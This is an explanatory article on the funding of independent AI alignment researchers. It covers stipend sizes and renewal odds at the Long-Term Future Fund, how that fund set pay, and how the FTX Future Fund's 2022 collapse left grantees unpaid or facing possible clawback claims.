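# Small grants for independent AI alignment researchers, and how unsteady they have been

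## Independent alignment researchers and the grants they live on

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, pursue the goals their builders and users intend. Some researchers run experiments, training and probing language models to look for behaviour such as deception. Others work on questions closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. Most people who do this research full time have an employer. According to the career review *AI safety technical research*, they generally work at major AI laboratories, in academia or in nonprofits, and the jobs can be very hard to get.

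An independent alignment researcher works on alignment without a job at a laboratory, university or research organisation. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) explains that "independent" means self-employed, so the researcher must decide what to work on and how it might be useful. It usually also means having no existing research agenda to follow. Some people live on grants while an established researcher mentors them, and as far as income goes, they are as independent as Wentworth.

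*Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* says that most people in the field are not independently wealthy, so they need either a job or a grant to pay for rent and food. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn's account of a four-year attempt to enter the field, also names funding as the main requirement. People without a job in the field usually rely on a stipend grant, which covers one person's living costs for a fixed period, often six to twelve months, and usually comes without an employee's benefits.

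### Why people work this way

Some people take up independent research as a trial. In the comments under Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, one reader who had just given notice at work and had about three years of savings asked how to find out quickly whether they were suited to it. They proposed doing eight weeks of research and then applying for a grant. The reply was that twelve to sixteen weeks was probably more realistic, since a newcomer spends much of the early period making an approach intelligible to other people.

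The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years the main place where an individual in this field could apply for money. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session opened by Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers explained that for many people near the margin of funding, the main expected benefit was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the work the grant paid for. There have also been grants for an even earlier stage. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* explains that a person could ask for a few weeks' money solely to work out what to do next.

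Some researchers work independently because they have an idea that no employer is paying anyone to pursue. Wentworth argues for independence because he thinks the field has no agreed framework yet, so somebody has to work outside the existing agendas, which employees mostly can't do. Others have practical reasons. A researcher called Steve wrote in the comments under Wentworth's post that he sought a grant because he did not want to move to another city, which ruled out the organisations that might have hired him.

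Some researchers are independent only while they are between a training programme and a job. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, ends after a set time, and its participants often have a half-finished project and no job offer. In 2023 many of them applied to the LTFF for money to continue, and a few months' delay in funding can end such a project.

### From application to renewal

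Most of the work of getting a grant comes before the application. Wentworth, summarising Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote that alignment researchers usually got funded through a reference from someone the managers trusted, public writing that showed they understood the problem, or, rarely, an application that showed this on its own. Newcomers have no references, so they normally start by writing publicly, much of it on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people in the field debate ideas. Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. Steve blogged in his free time for about a year before applying, while working full-time and raising children.

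The application form is short. EA Funds, the group of donor-financed funds that included the LTFF, advertised in *Get funding for your high-impact project* that applying took less than an hour and that it accepted applications at any time of year. Wentworth spent about a day on each of his applications. Habryka advised applicants to write as if they were explaining their plan in an email, which people used to academic proposals apparently found hard.

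*Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spinoff that LTFF people announced in 2023, describes a typical procedure for assessing applications. One grantmaker, the principal investigator, writes up the proposal's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues who choose to read it add their own scores. If the average clears a threshold, which the fund put between 2.5 and 3, the proposal goes to other reviewers for checks on matters like charity law, and almost all pass. The applicant then signs the paperwork and gets the money. Assessment can be much less thorough when a fund is overloaded. In September 2023 an LTFF manager said that the vast majority of grants at the time each got an evaluation from just one fund manager, followed by a sanity check from the fund's chair.

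A stipend grant has to reach the researcher in time to pay the rent. More formal funders can work differently. The Alignment Project, a research programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is open to independent teams as well as universities. It pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has submitted reports against milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances. Someone with no salary and no savings could hardly start work on those terms.

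When a grant ends, the recipient normally tells the funder what came of the work, but the public may not hear about the grant. EA Funds used to publish a report on every grant. It later let recipients opt out because, according to *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, several people had not applied to avoid being named publicly. Some worried about future employers, and others were seeking help with their mental health and did not want that widely known.

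When a grant ends, the researcher applies again. EA Funds would consider longer commitments, according to *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think*, but it typically made one-off decisions and had some turnover among its managers, so a second application might be reviewed by someone who didn't know about the first. A good record did not guarantee another grant either. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list of lightly fictionalised cases that the LTFF had narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to *continue* independent safety research.

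The timing is awkward even when everything goes well. If a grant runs for six months and a decision takes two, the researcher has to apply again by the end of the fourth month to avoid a gap, with four months of work to show.

### Compared with a salary or a university grant

Much of the grant money for independent alignment researchers comes from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar or per career. *Grantees, how do you structure your finances and career?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a $50,000 grant was better or worse than a $50,000 salary. The poster suspected it was a lot worse after adding up health insurance, disability cover and a pension. Someone replied that the poster "would essentially be a freelancer."

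Researchers living on a stipend grant seem to be in a similar position to freelancers, except that a freelancer can have several clients and most of these grantees have only one funder. They have no employer and so no notice period, and the money stops when the grant ends. They are also largely responsible for their own tax. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* more or less answered no. The fund warned that many countries treat a grant as self-employment income when it is a person's main source of money, and that recipients had to declare it and pay the tax themselves, though they could include the cost of a tax adviser in their application. Grants for living costs are mostly taxed this way, while grants that cover only project expenses often are not. Some countries exempt research stipends, so the same award can be worth noticeably more in one country than in another.

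A PhD stipend resembles these grants most closely in that it is also a modest sum for one person to do research, but it usually runs for several years, and the student has a supervisor and a university that keeps its own records of the student's progress. The university provides this structure even when a philanthropist pays. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, a student who reduces their enrolled hours without moving the end date returns a matching part of the money, and one who needs more time can by default get up to six months. These terms depend on enrolment, and an independent researcher isn't enrolled anywhere.

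An ordinary university research grant goes to the institution, which employs the researcher and keeps employing them, at least for a while, if the next proposal fails. Some new AI safety funding is still available only through institutions. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders in the field and what they support, describes a $5 million fund that the company Mercor announced in September 2026. Its awards go to the researcher's university, nonprofit or company, which excludes anyone without such an affiliation.

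### Who pays, and what a funding bar is

The funders that matter most for independent researchers include the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the FTX Future Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund. The LTFF, which gave money from 2017 until August 2026, used donations to make grants, mostly in the tens of thousands of dollars, and aimed to be a default source of funding for individuals and new organisations. The FTX Future Fund drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and lasted for most of 2022. Lightspeed Grants was a 2023 programme designed for fast decisions. It used the S-process, in which evaluators rate projects at different funding levels and donors choose how much weight each evaluator gets. Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023 as a website where applicants post proposals in public and anyone can fund them.

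Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is much larger than any of these and mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving in AI safety at about $409 million, against $1.2 million for the LTFF. Little of that was open to a lone researcher with a proposal, because Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, according to its *Apply for Funding*. The relevant exception is its career transition funding, which pays for graduate study, training and similar steps towards a new career. The training organisation BlueDot Impact took over this funding in September 2026.

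Some of these funders decide by committee and some by regranting. In regranting, a donor gives each of several chosen people, called regrantors, their own budget, and each can recommend grants without asking the others. Both the FTX Future Fund and Manifund have worked this way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, has a version in which around 40 people each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000. An applicant therefore needs to convince only one person, but that person may be gone next time. The forum poster with the $50,000 question wondered whether the same regrantors would still be there in a year.

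A funding bar is the minimum score or estimated value an application needs to get funded. If three managers give an application 4, 3 and 2 on the scoring scale above, its average of 3 clears a bar of 2.5 but not one of 3.5. A fund raises its bar when it has less money, or when better applications compete for the same amount. Applications from the 2023 MATS participants raised the bar in the second way, because they were numerous and better than usual.

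### How the money becomes unsteady

A funder can close overnight or in an orderly way, as when the LTFF's managers decided to step back and announced it in *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds immediately opened a successor with a similar remit, the *Transformative AI Fund*, but a researcher whose work the old managers knew may have to explain it from the beginning to somebody else. When a funder closes, the remaining funders don't automatically take on the researchers it supported. In the 2023 question session, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, and said that it then had no open applications for direct AI safety research.

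A funder can also stay open but raise its standards, which is harder to see from outside because the website and application form look the same. A researcher whose work would have earned a renewal last year is now turned down, and may well conclude that the work has got worse.

Grant decisions can also come late. Linch estimated in September 2023 that the LTFF took about a month to answer in the median case and about two months on average, while the LTFF still promised on its website to reply within eight weeks. These figures imply that the slower half of applicants waited three months or more on average. A wait like that is manageable for someone with a salary. Steve kept his job while he looked for funding, and although the LTFF turned him down, his application was passed around and another funder made him an offer a few months later. But an applicant whose stipend runs out six weeks into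 the wait has to find another way to pay the rent, even though the grant may eventually be approved.

A higher funding bar can also delay decisions. Linch said the delays were partly because the fund was holding applications that cleared its old bar but not its new one, hoping for more donations and trying to interest other funders in those applications. A colleague added that the higher bar also slowed borderline cases, because the managers were now choosing between stronger proposals and thought longer about each. Applicants may therefore hear nothing, rather than receive a rejection that would prompt them to start looking for a job.

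## What the Long-Term Future Fund paid, and for how long, up to 2022

In 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) money went to organisations. Nick Beckstead, who made the decisions for it and a sister fund, divided about $917,000 from the LTFF among four charities (Beckstead, 2018, *July 2018*). More than half went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of alignment. He hoped other programmes would pay for new projects.

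By early 2019 a committee ran the fund, and it accepted applications for about a month. It then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, so it reopened applications for two more weeks (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019 grant recommendations*, 2019). Its grants to individuals in early 2019 included $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study current AI techniques before a PhD. *August 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) covers another month-long application period, which led to 13 grants.

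The fund took applications in rounds, so someone whose stipend ran out just after a round closed normally had to wait for the next one, although the managers made a few grants between rounds. In mid-2021, with Asya Bergal as chair, the fund switched to rolling applications, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*.

The fund was also growing quickly. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) predicted spending of $3 million to $8 million for 2021. The grants in that year's three payout reports, which start from November 2020, total about $4.7 million. In the last of these reports, *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues began to shorten their explanations of individual grants because there were too many to describe at the old length. Applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month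 in early 2023, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the payout report for the sixteen months from January 2022.

| Payout report | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 13 | $415,697 | $32,000 |
| May 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | $61,100 |
| July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | $54,600 |
| December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | $61,200 |
| April 2023 (sixteen months) | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 |

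The average grant fell after 2021, but this doesn't show that researchers were paid less. The 2022 list includes many very small grants for laptops, conference travel and online courses, including $745 for one person to take part in a machine learning safety course. It also includes $401,537 for a research group on AI governance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a person could expect to receive for six months of alignment research.

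Small donors could not keep up with this growth. Jaan Tallinn gave the LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in mid-2021, and *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1,417,000 from him. At the end of that year, Bergal guessed that the LTFF would rely mainly on larger funders from then on. Open Philanthropy alone supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. Nobody seems to have been very worried about this at the time. Evan Hubinger, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote in 2021 that he didn't think AI safety was very short of funding, and that the fund could probably raise the money if it found good people to support.

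### Why the totals for 2022 differ

Bergal and colleagues counted 327 grants and $12.16 million in payments between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund accepted 50.0% of the applications it fully assessed, or 37.4% when including those that managers rejected without a full assessment. The median response time was 29 days.

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a post for potential donors, gives a second count. The Long-Term Future Fund reported receiving 878 applications from March 2022 to March 2023 and funding 263 of them, for about $9.1 million, or $34,600 each on average. This period falls entirely within the sixteen months of the payout report, so adding the two totals would count most of these grants twice.

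Most of the difference between the totals comes from the length of the periods. The payout report's total averages $760,000 a month. The donor post's total averages $700,000 a month if "March to March" means thirteen months, or $760,000 if it means twelve. Either way, the fund was paying out roughly $9 million a year.

The payout report also gives more than one total. The managers recommended $13.0 million in grants but had paid only $12.16 million, partly because some approved grants had not gone out yet, including $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher the fund had supported since 2020. The report's heading gives $12.6 million, which Bergal and colleagues do not explain.

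Adding up the published grants gives another total. The list includes approved grants that the fund had not paid, and it leaves out 52 recipients who asked for no public report and received $1.41 million in total. Some amounts also conflict. Solomon Sia's grant for work on regulating prediction markets is $71,000 in the written explanation and $138,000 in the list. EA Funds' *Grants Database* also records what managers recommended, and it mixes the LTFF's grants with those for animal welfare and global health unless the user filters them.

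The acceptance rates don't match either. The donor post's figures give a rate of 30%, well below 37.4%, for mostly the same months. Some of the 878 applicants had probably withdrawn or were still waiting for an answer when the fund counted them, which would fit with applications arriving faster every few months.

### A typical stipend

The payout report lists grants in enough detail to work out what individual alignment researchers usually got. Thirty-three of its grants dated 2022 went to individuals and have summaries that use the word "stipend", give a length in months or years, and describe technical AI safety or alignment research, or training for it. This count excludes degrees and stipends for setting up courses or local groups.

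The median grant was $40,000. Of the 33 grants, thirteen were for six months, eleven were for a year, and the other nine were for between three and nine months. Dividing each grant by its length gives a median of $6,667 a month, equivalent to $80,000 a year before tax. Two of the grants are borderline, because one person was learning about alignment to develop a course and another was about to join an AI governance programme. Without those two, the median grant would be $43,600 and the monthly median would stay the same.

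The stipends varied widely. The middle half paid between about $3,300 and $8,000 a month, but one anonymous researcher got $7,645 for a year, or about $640 a month. Six-month stipends alone ranged from $15,000 to $70,000. Some of this variation reflects where people lived and what they could have earned there. A few grants also included equipment or computing costs, and one was for part-time work, so the monthly figures are only a rough measure of pay.

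Year-long stipends had a higher median rate, at $8,000 a month. The managers may have given longer commitments to people whose work they already trusted, but that can't fully explain the higher rate, because three of the eleven year-long stipends paid $25,000 or less in total. At least four of the 33 stipends went to people continuing work from the MATS training programme, and three of those four were for six months.

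John Wentworth's grants show how much one person's terms could improve. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI systems will tend to learn the same concepts that people use. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. The fund did not publish how long the money was meant to last, so the monthly rate is unknown. Later that year he got $50,000 for six months of general research. The managers referred that application to a private donor because they thought a charity might not be able to pay for such open-ended work. In September 2022 the fund gave him $180,000 for a year, or $15,000 a month, the highest rate in the sample.

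The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues in the payout report that followed *April 2023*. This was the median stipend, at exactly the median monthly rate, and Smith had to get it approved again each time. His January 2022 grant was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and his September 2022 grant was for shard theory, which concerns how training shapes what a system comes to value. He and his collaborators later published work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding directions inside a language model that a person can interpret. Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who posts as Linch, thought that research on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field told the fund that Anthropic's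 version was much more valuable than the independent one.

"Every six months" may be slightly inexact. The fund dated its two 2022 decisions on Smith eight months apart, and each stipend covered six months. This doesn't prove he went unpaid for two months, since a decision date is not a payment date and he may have started late.

### How the fund decided what to pay

For most applicants, especially new ones, the managers' rule of thumb was to pay roughly 70% of what the applicant would expect to earn in industry. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, described the procedure in the appendix he wrote for Bergal and colleagues. Once a manager had decided an applicant was worth funding, they estimated what the person would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the applicant got what they had asked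 for. If not, the manager considered changing the amount, taking into account things like the applicant's track record, and was more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the size of the grant.

A hypothetical programmer who could earn $120,000 a year would have a reference point of $84,000, or $42,000 for six months. The manager would probably reduce a six-month request for $60,000, but if she asked for $25,000, she might get only that. This probably also contributed to the wide spread in the sample, since people who didn't know the rule could ask for too little. If the rule applied exactly to the median stipend of $80,000 a year, it would imply industry pay of about $114,000.

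Oliver Habryka, who had used the same 30% discount as an anchor, wanted stipends high enough to keep good people from going into industry. But he didn't want them to match industry pay, which might attract people who liked the idea of a full income with little supervision. A public rule also let applicants work out a reasonable request. A guest manager explained elsewhere that there were exceptions. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably not get 70% of it, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it, and managers also considered family and the local cost of living.

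Habryka thought that self-employed people should get about 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Parikh's procedure has no separate step for this. By Habryka's estimate, a researcher who leaves a $100,000 job for a $70,000 grant gets the equivalent of a salary of about $50,000 to $58,000.

A commenter on the payout report objected that industry was the wrong comparison. Most of the individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research, so the commenter asked why the LTFF didn't pay them about what they would earn in academia. The reply was that much of a professor's compensation is prestige and tenure, whereas the LTFF, like a company, could offer only money. The commenter also doubted that the academic salaries under discussion were representative, because the first Berkeley computer science professor they looked up had earned over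 $300,000.

The point about tenure is good, and if anything it applies more strongly to someone on a six-month grant. The example of the Berkeley professor is less convincing. Another commenter thought most grantees were at the level of graduate students, postdocs or early-career professors, who earn much less, so academic pay would have meant a smaller grant for many of them. The better argument for using industry pay as the yardstick is that the fund had to compete with it, at least for people who could have got those jobs. Parikh believed that many grantees could have, and that some could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI laboratory.

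After FTX collapsed, Habryka wondered whether the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some people, so that its money would last longer when donations fell.

### What a series of short grants adds up to

A researcher who depends on stipends needs to know how long the money is likely to last across several grants. If every grant lasts L months, every renewal has the same chance p of success, and funding ends at the first rejection, the researcher can expect L/(1 − p) months in total. This is the sum of L months from the grant they already have, L × p from the first possible renewal, L × p² from the second, and so on.

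In a hypothetical case where grants last six months and each has a 50% chance of renewal, the expected funded time is 6/(1 − 0.5), or 12 months.

| Chance of each renewal | Six-month grants | Twelve-month grants |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 months | 17 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 70% | 20 months | 40 months |
| 80% | 30 months | 60 months |

With six-month grants and a 50% renewal rate, researchers would get 12 months of funding on average. But half would be funded for only six months, and the few who were renewed repeatedly would raise the average. Only one in eight would reach two years, which takes three renewals in a row. The renewal rate would have to be about 83% for the average to reach three years, about the length of a short PhD.

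Gaps between grants also reduce pay. Suppose a researcher gets $40,000 for six months, then waits two months without pay for the next grant. Their income averages $5,000 a month instead of $6,667, or $60,000 a year instead of $80,000. With a year-long grant of $80,000 and the same two-month gap, they would average about $5,700 a month. The gap reduces average monthly income by 25% with the six-month grant and 14% with the year-long one.

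A median response time of 29 days suggests that many people could avoid a gap by applying early, but half of applicants waited longer than that. When Bergal left the fund, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that most of her thoughts about what could have gone better concerned grantees' experience, and that she had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's choices had declined. The fund did sometimes pay for gaps. In March 2023, for example, it gave someone who already had a job lined up at a think tank $12,000 to live on for two months while they waited to start.

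### Why acceptance rates don't give the chance of renewal

The 50% in the example happens to match the LTFF's acceptance rate without desk rejections. That rate covers all sorts of applications, including ones for travel, university fees and new organisations, and Bergal and colleagues do not separate first-time applicants from returning ones, so it can't be read as a researcher's chance of getting another grant. The 37.4% figure is probably even less useful here, because a manager is unlikely to desk-reject a former grantee.

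A good record helped some people. When Hubinger recommended Wentworth's $35,000 grant, he argued that researchers who had proved themselves should have "a sort of tenure", so they could follow ideas that other people didn't find exciting. Habryka supported Turner repeatedly, even though he strongly disagreed with much of Turner's research direction, because he thought the work was good and had found more value in it than he expected. Researchers like these presumably had a chance of renewal well above 50%.

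Second and third grants could also be harder to justify than first ones. Adam Gleave, another manager, said he applied a fairly high bar to long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. He supported $60,000 for Adam Shimi to work independently for a year, partly because Hubinger was meeting Shimi for about an hour a week and Shimi was looking for a permanent position. Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting, got $80,401 when she applied for a third grant. But Daniel Eth, the manager who assessed her application, wrote at length that staying independent for so long risked drifting away from what the field needs, getting too little feedback, and producing work that few people notice.

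Applicants whose first grant had produced little were in a worse position. In its post for donors, the Long-Term Future Fund described fictional applications that it considered representative. In one, a computer science PhD who had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results, asked for $85,000 to spend a year on a different area. The fund would have supported this only at the lower funding bar it used before November 2022.

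The grants list can't settle the question, because it shows only successful applications. Maximilian Kaufmann received three grants in twelve months, first $7,000, then $20,000 for four months, then $45,000 for nine months. Others appear only once, but the list doesn't show how many of them the fund later turned down, and how many didn't reapply because they had found a job or decided that research didn't suit them. For someone like Shimi, who wanted a permanent position, not needing a renewal would have been a good result.

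The chance of renewal also changed over time for reasons outside the researcher's control. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the funding bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants they made earlier that year.

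## The FTX Future Fund: rapid grants in 2022, collapse in November

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its threshold for funding grants at the end of 2022 because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had just gone bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been funding the FTX Future Fund, which had become one of the largest and quickest funders in the field within a few months. When FTX failed, some researchers lost money they were counting on, and others worried they might have to repay money they had already spent.

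The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. Its chief executive was Nick Beckstead, who had made the LTFF's decisions in 2018, and his small team included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who posted online as leopold. The team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle spend up to $1 billion (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*). Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried. The other major contributors were Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all executives at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so the fortunes of all four named donors depended on the same group of companies.

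### How the money reached individuals

The fund supported work in ten areas, including AI, pandemic prevention and economic growth. Anyone could apply during a three-week open call and ask for any amount, and Beckstead confirmed that a professional could apply without an organisation. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or about 4%, according to Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Applications that focused squarely on the fund's main interests were accepted at a much higher rate.

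The fund also gave money through regrantors. It started with 21 in February and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, leopold and Beckstead (2022) wrote that they expected regrantors to come up with their own ideas and deal with the recipients themselves. Regrantors could fund people they knew, as long as they disclosed any conflict of interest. The staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and otherwise expected to approve it.

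The fund's staff also made grants of their own. By mid-June the three routes had produced these results, in figures that Beckstead and colleagues rounded:

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Number under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 6 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 3 |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 119 |

Almost all the small grants came from regrantors, as did 60 of the 76 grants for AI. An alignment researcher who wanted a stipend therefore had a much better chance with a regrantor than with the open call, but the fund didn't publish the regrantors' names. When a reader of the June update asked for a list, other commenters gave reasons to keep it private. They said applicants might overwhelm regrantors with emails, or study a regrantor's writing and tailor a proposal to that person's tastes. One commenter worried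 that a known regrantor would suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money, and suggested that regrantors post anonymously about what they were looking for, with a form attached.

These are sensible reasons, but privacy favoured people who already knew a regrantor. Even that might not have helped much, since more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June. Linchuan Zhang replied in the same discussion that people seeking money to learn alignment research should consider the LTFF, which had more capacity to assess them than many individual regrantors had.

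The fund's stipends were similar in size to the LTFF's. Andi Peng got $42,600 for salary and computing costs for alignment research, and Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for AI safety research. Beckstead and colleagues did not give the length of either grant, so the monthly pay can't be compared. Both were among more than 30 grants for training or career changes, which ranged from $1,450 to $175,000 depending on their length and the recipient's seniority. More than 20 promising university students also got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

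Small grants were a tiny part of the fund's spending. The 119 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, an average of roughly $17,000, while the 41 largest grants and investments totaled $109 million. The LTFF was paying out around $760,000 a month at the time, or $2.7 million over the same three and a half months, though some of its grants were above $50,000. The Future Fund therefore probably didn't give much more in stipends to individuals than the LTFF did.

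It is also unclear how much of the $132 million had reached anyone by June. Later news stories generally described the money as spent. Beckstead and colleagues wrote of grants the fund had "made", but some of these were for "up to" a set amount, and at least one was meant to pay for three years of work. They expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon. A grant's appearance on the fund's public list therefore did not prove that the money had been paid, and some recipients were still waiting for theirs in November.

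### What applicants came to expect

In 2021 an alignment researcher typically asked the LTFF for a few tens of thousands of dollars and waited several weeks. The Future Fund asked applicants how much money per year their project could productively use at its largest scale. Some asked for tens or even hundreds of millions. The fund's staff liked the ambition but mostly wanted projects that started small and grew once they were working.

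The Future Fund was also unusually fast. It normally reviewed a regrantor's recommendation within 72 hours, compared with a median of 29 days for an LTFF application. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a job offer from a law firm. That speed would presumably have been just as useful to an alignment researcher with a job offer.

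The open call took longer, although most applicants had an answer or an update within about two weeks. About 12% of applications needed more time. On 5 April, fifteen days after the deadline, an applicant commented on Beckstead and colleagues' launch announcement that most people were expecting to have heard by then, and asked for an update. One person was still waiting in July.

Money also seemed plentiful. At the launch, a commenter asked what the new fund would add, because they had the impression that Open Philanthropy already had more money than good projects to spend it on. The Future Fund's budget was many times the LTFF's. A newcomer in the summer of 2022 could reasonably have concluded that a good researcher would always find someone to pay them, and that leaving a job carried little financial risk.

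Even without the collapse, the Future Fund would have been an uncertain source of long-term income. Regrantors had about six months to spend their budgets. The regranting trial was due to end around October, when the staff would decide whether to continue it, and the staff had no plans for another open call in the next few months. A researcher who got a six-month grant in April couldn't be sure that the same regrantor would have any money left in October. Regrantors' pay also depended partly on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. That gave them a reason to look for projects that could grow into organisations, and a lone researcher seeking another six months of funding was less likely to build one.

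### November 2022

FTX stopped customer withdrawals in the second week of November. The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). FTX and more than 130 related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware the next day. Fortune had already reported the resignation on the morning of the filing, though some later accounts date the resignation to that day.

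In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether the business funding the grants was legitimate. They thought there would be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but gave no total. They set up an email address for grantees and offered to answer questions as private individuals.

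Someone with a signed grant agreement and no payment might qualify as an unsecured creditor, meaning that FTX owed them money but had pledged no property to guarantee it. They could file a claim and wait with everyone else FTX owed, including customers who had lost their savings. Nobody knew then whether anything would be left for unsecured creditors. Even a successful claim would take far too long to replace a stipend due to start in December.

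Korbinian Kettnaker was doing a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge when he lost his FTX funding. He told journalists that he had been forced to drop out, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). He was one of many academics affected. At least 20 researchers at top universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had received a total of more than $13 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the Reuters story.

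### The two repayment claims

People who had already received their money might have to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property becomes an estate, which administrators use to repay the people the company owes. American law also lets the estate recover some payments the company made before it went bankrupt, so that the last few people to get money out don't benefit at the expense of everyone else. A demand to return such a payment is called a clawback, and the estate could base one on either of two claims.

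A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from 13 August 2022 onwards. The estate has to show that the company was already insolvent, that it was paying a debt it owed, and that the recipient got more than they would have from a share in the bankruptcy. It doesn't have to show wrongdoing. The recipient can argue, among other defences, that the payment was an ordinary part of the company's business. It was unclear how these rules applied to charitable grants. A signed grant agreement might create a debt, for instance, but a simple gift probably wouldn't.

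A fraudulent-transfer claim can cover payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed, so every grant it had paid fell within that period. The estate can argue that the company moved money to keep it from creditors, or that the company was insolvent and got too little in return, whatever its intentions. The word "fraudulent" describes the payment, so even a completely honest recipient can face a claim. The second argument is awkward for a researcher because a good alignment paper might be valuable to the world but gives FTX no money to repay its creditors.

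The risk of a claim also depended on which organisation had sent the money. Some grants came from the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit that wasn't part of the bankruptcy, while others seem to have come from companies that were, such as Alameda. A foundation grant was safer, but a claim was still possible because an estate can sometimes follow money from one recipient to the next. A later recipient has a defence if they gave something of value for the money, in good faith and without knowing about the problem. A researcher's landlord would be fairly safe because they provided a flat in exchange for the rent, and the researcher could make a weaker version of the same argument.

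Suppose a researcher received a $40,000 stipend in September 2022 and had spent it all on living costs by March 2023. The estate could still demand $40,000, because having spent the money isn't in itself a defence. The researcher might then have to repay six months of income with no employer and perhaps no new grant. If the stipend had arrived in April 2022, the estate couldn't have made a preference claim. It would have needed a fraudulent-transfer claim, which is usually harder to prove and which lawyers expected it to use mainly for larger sums.

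The estate had two years from the filing, until November 2024, to sue for the return of grant money. During that time, a cautious grantee who still had some of the money had to decide whether to spend it on the research it was meant for or keep it in the bank in case the estate asked for it back.

### What the estate asked for

AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* (2023) reported that FTX's new managers, led by John Ray, were asking for charitable donations back by January 2023. Recipients had already spent some of the money, and the payments had come from so many sources that they were hard to add up. In early February, FTX told people who had received payments to return them by the end of the month, in a notice that didn't mention the Future Fund directly. That spring, none of the fund's recipients had received a formal demand letter, according to The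 Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

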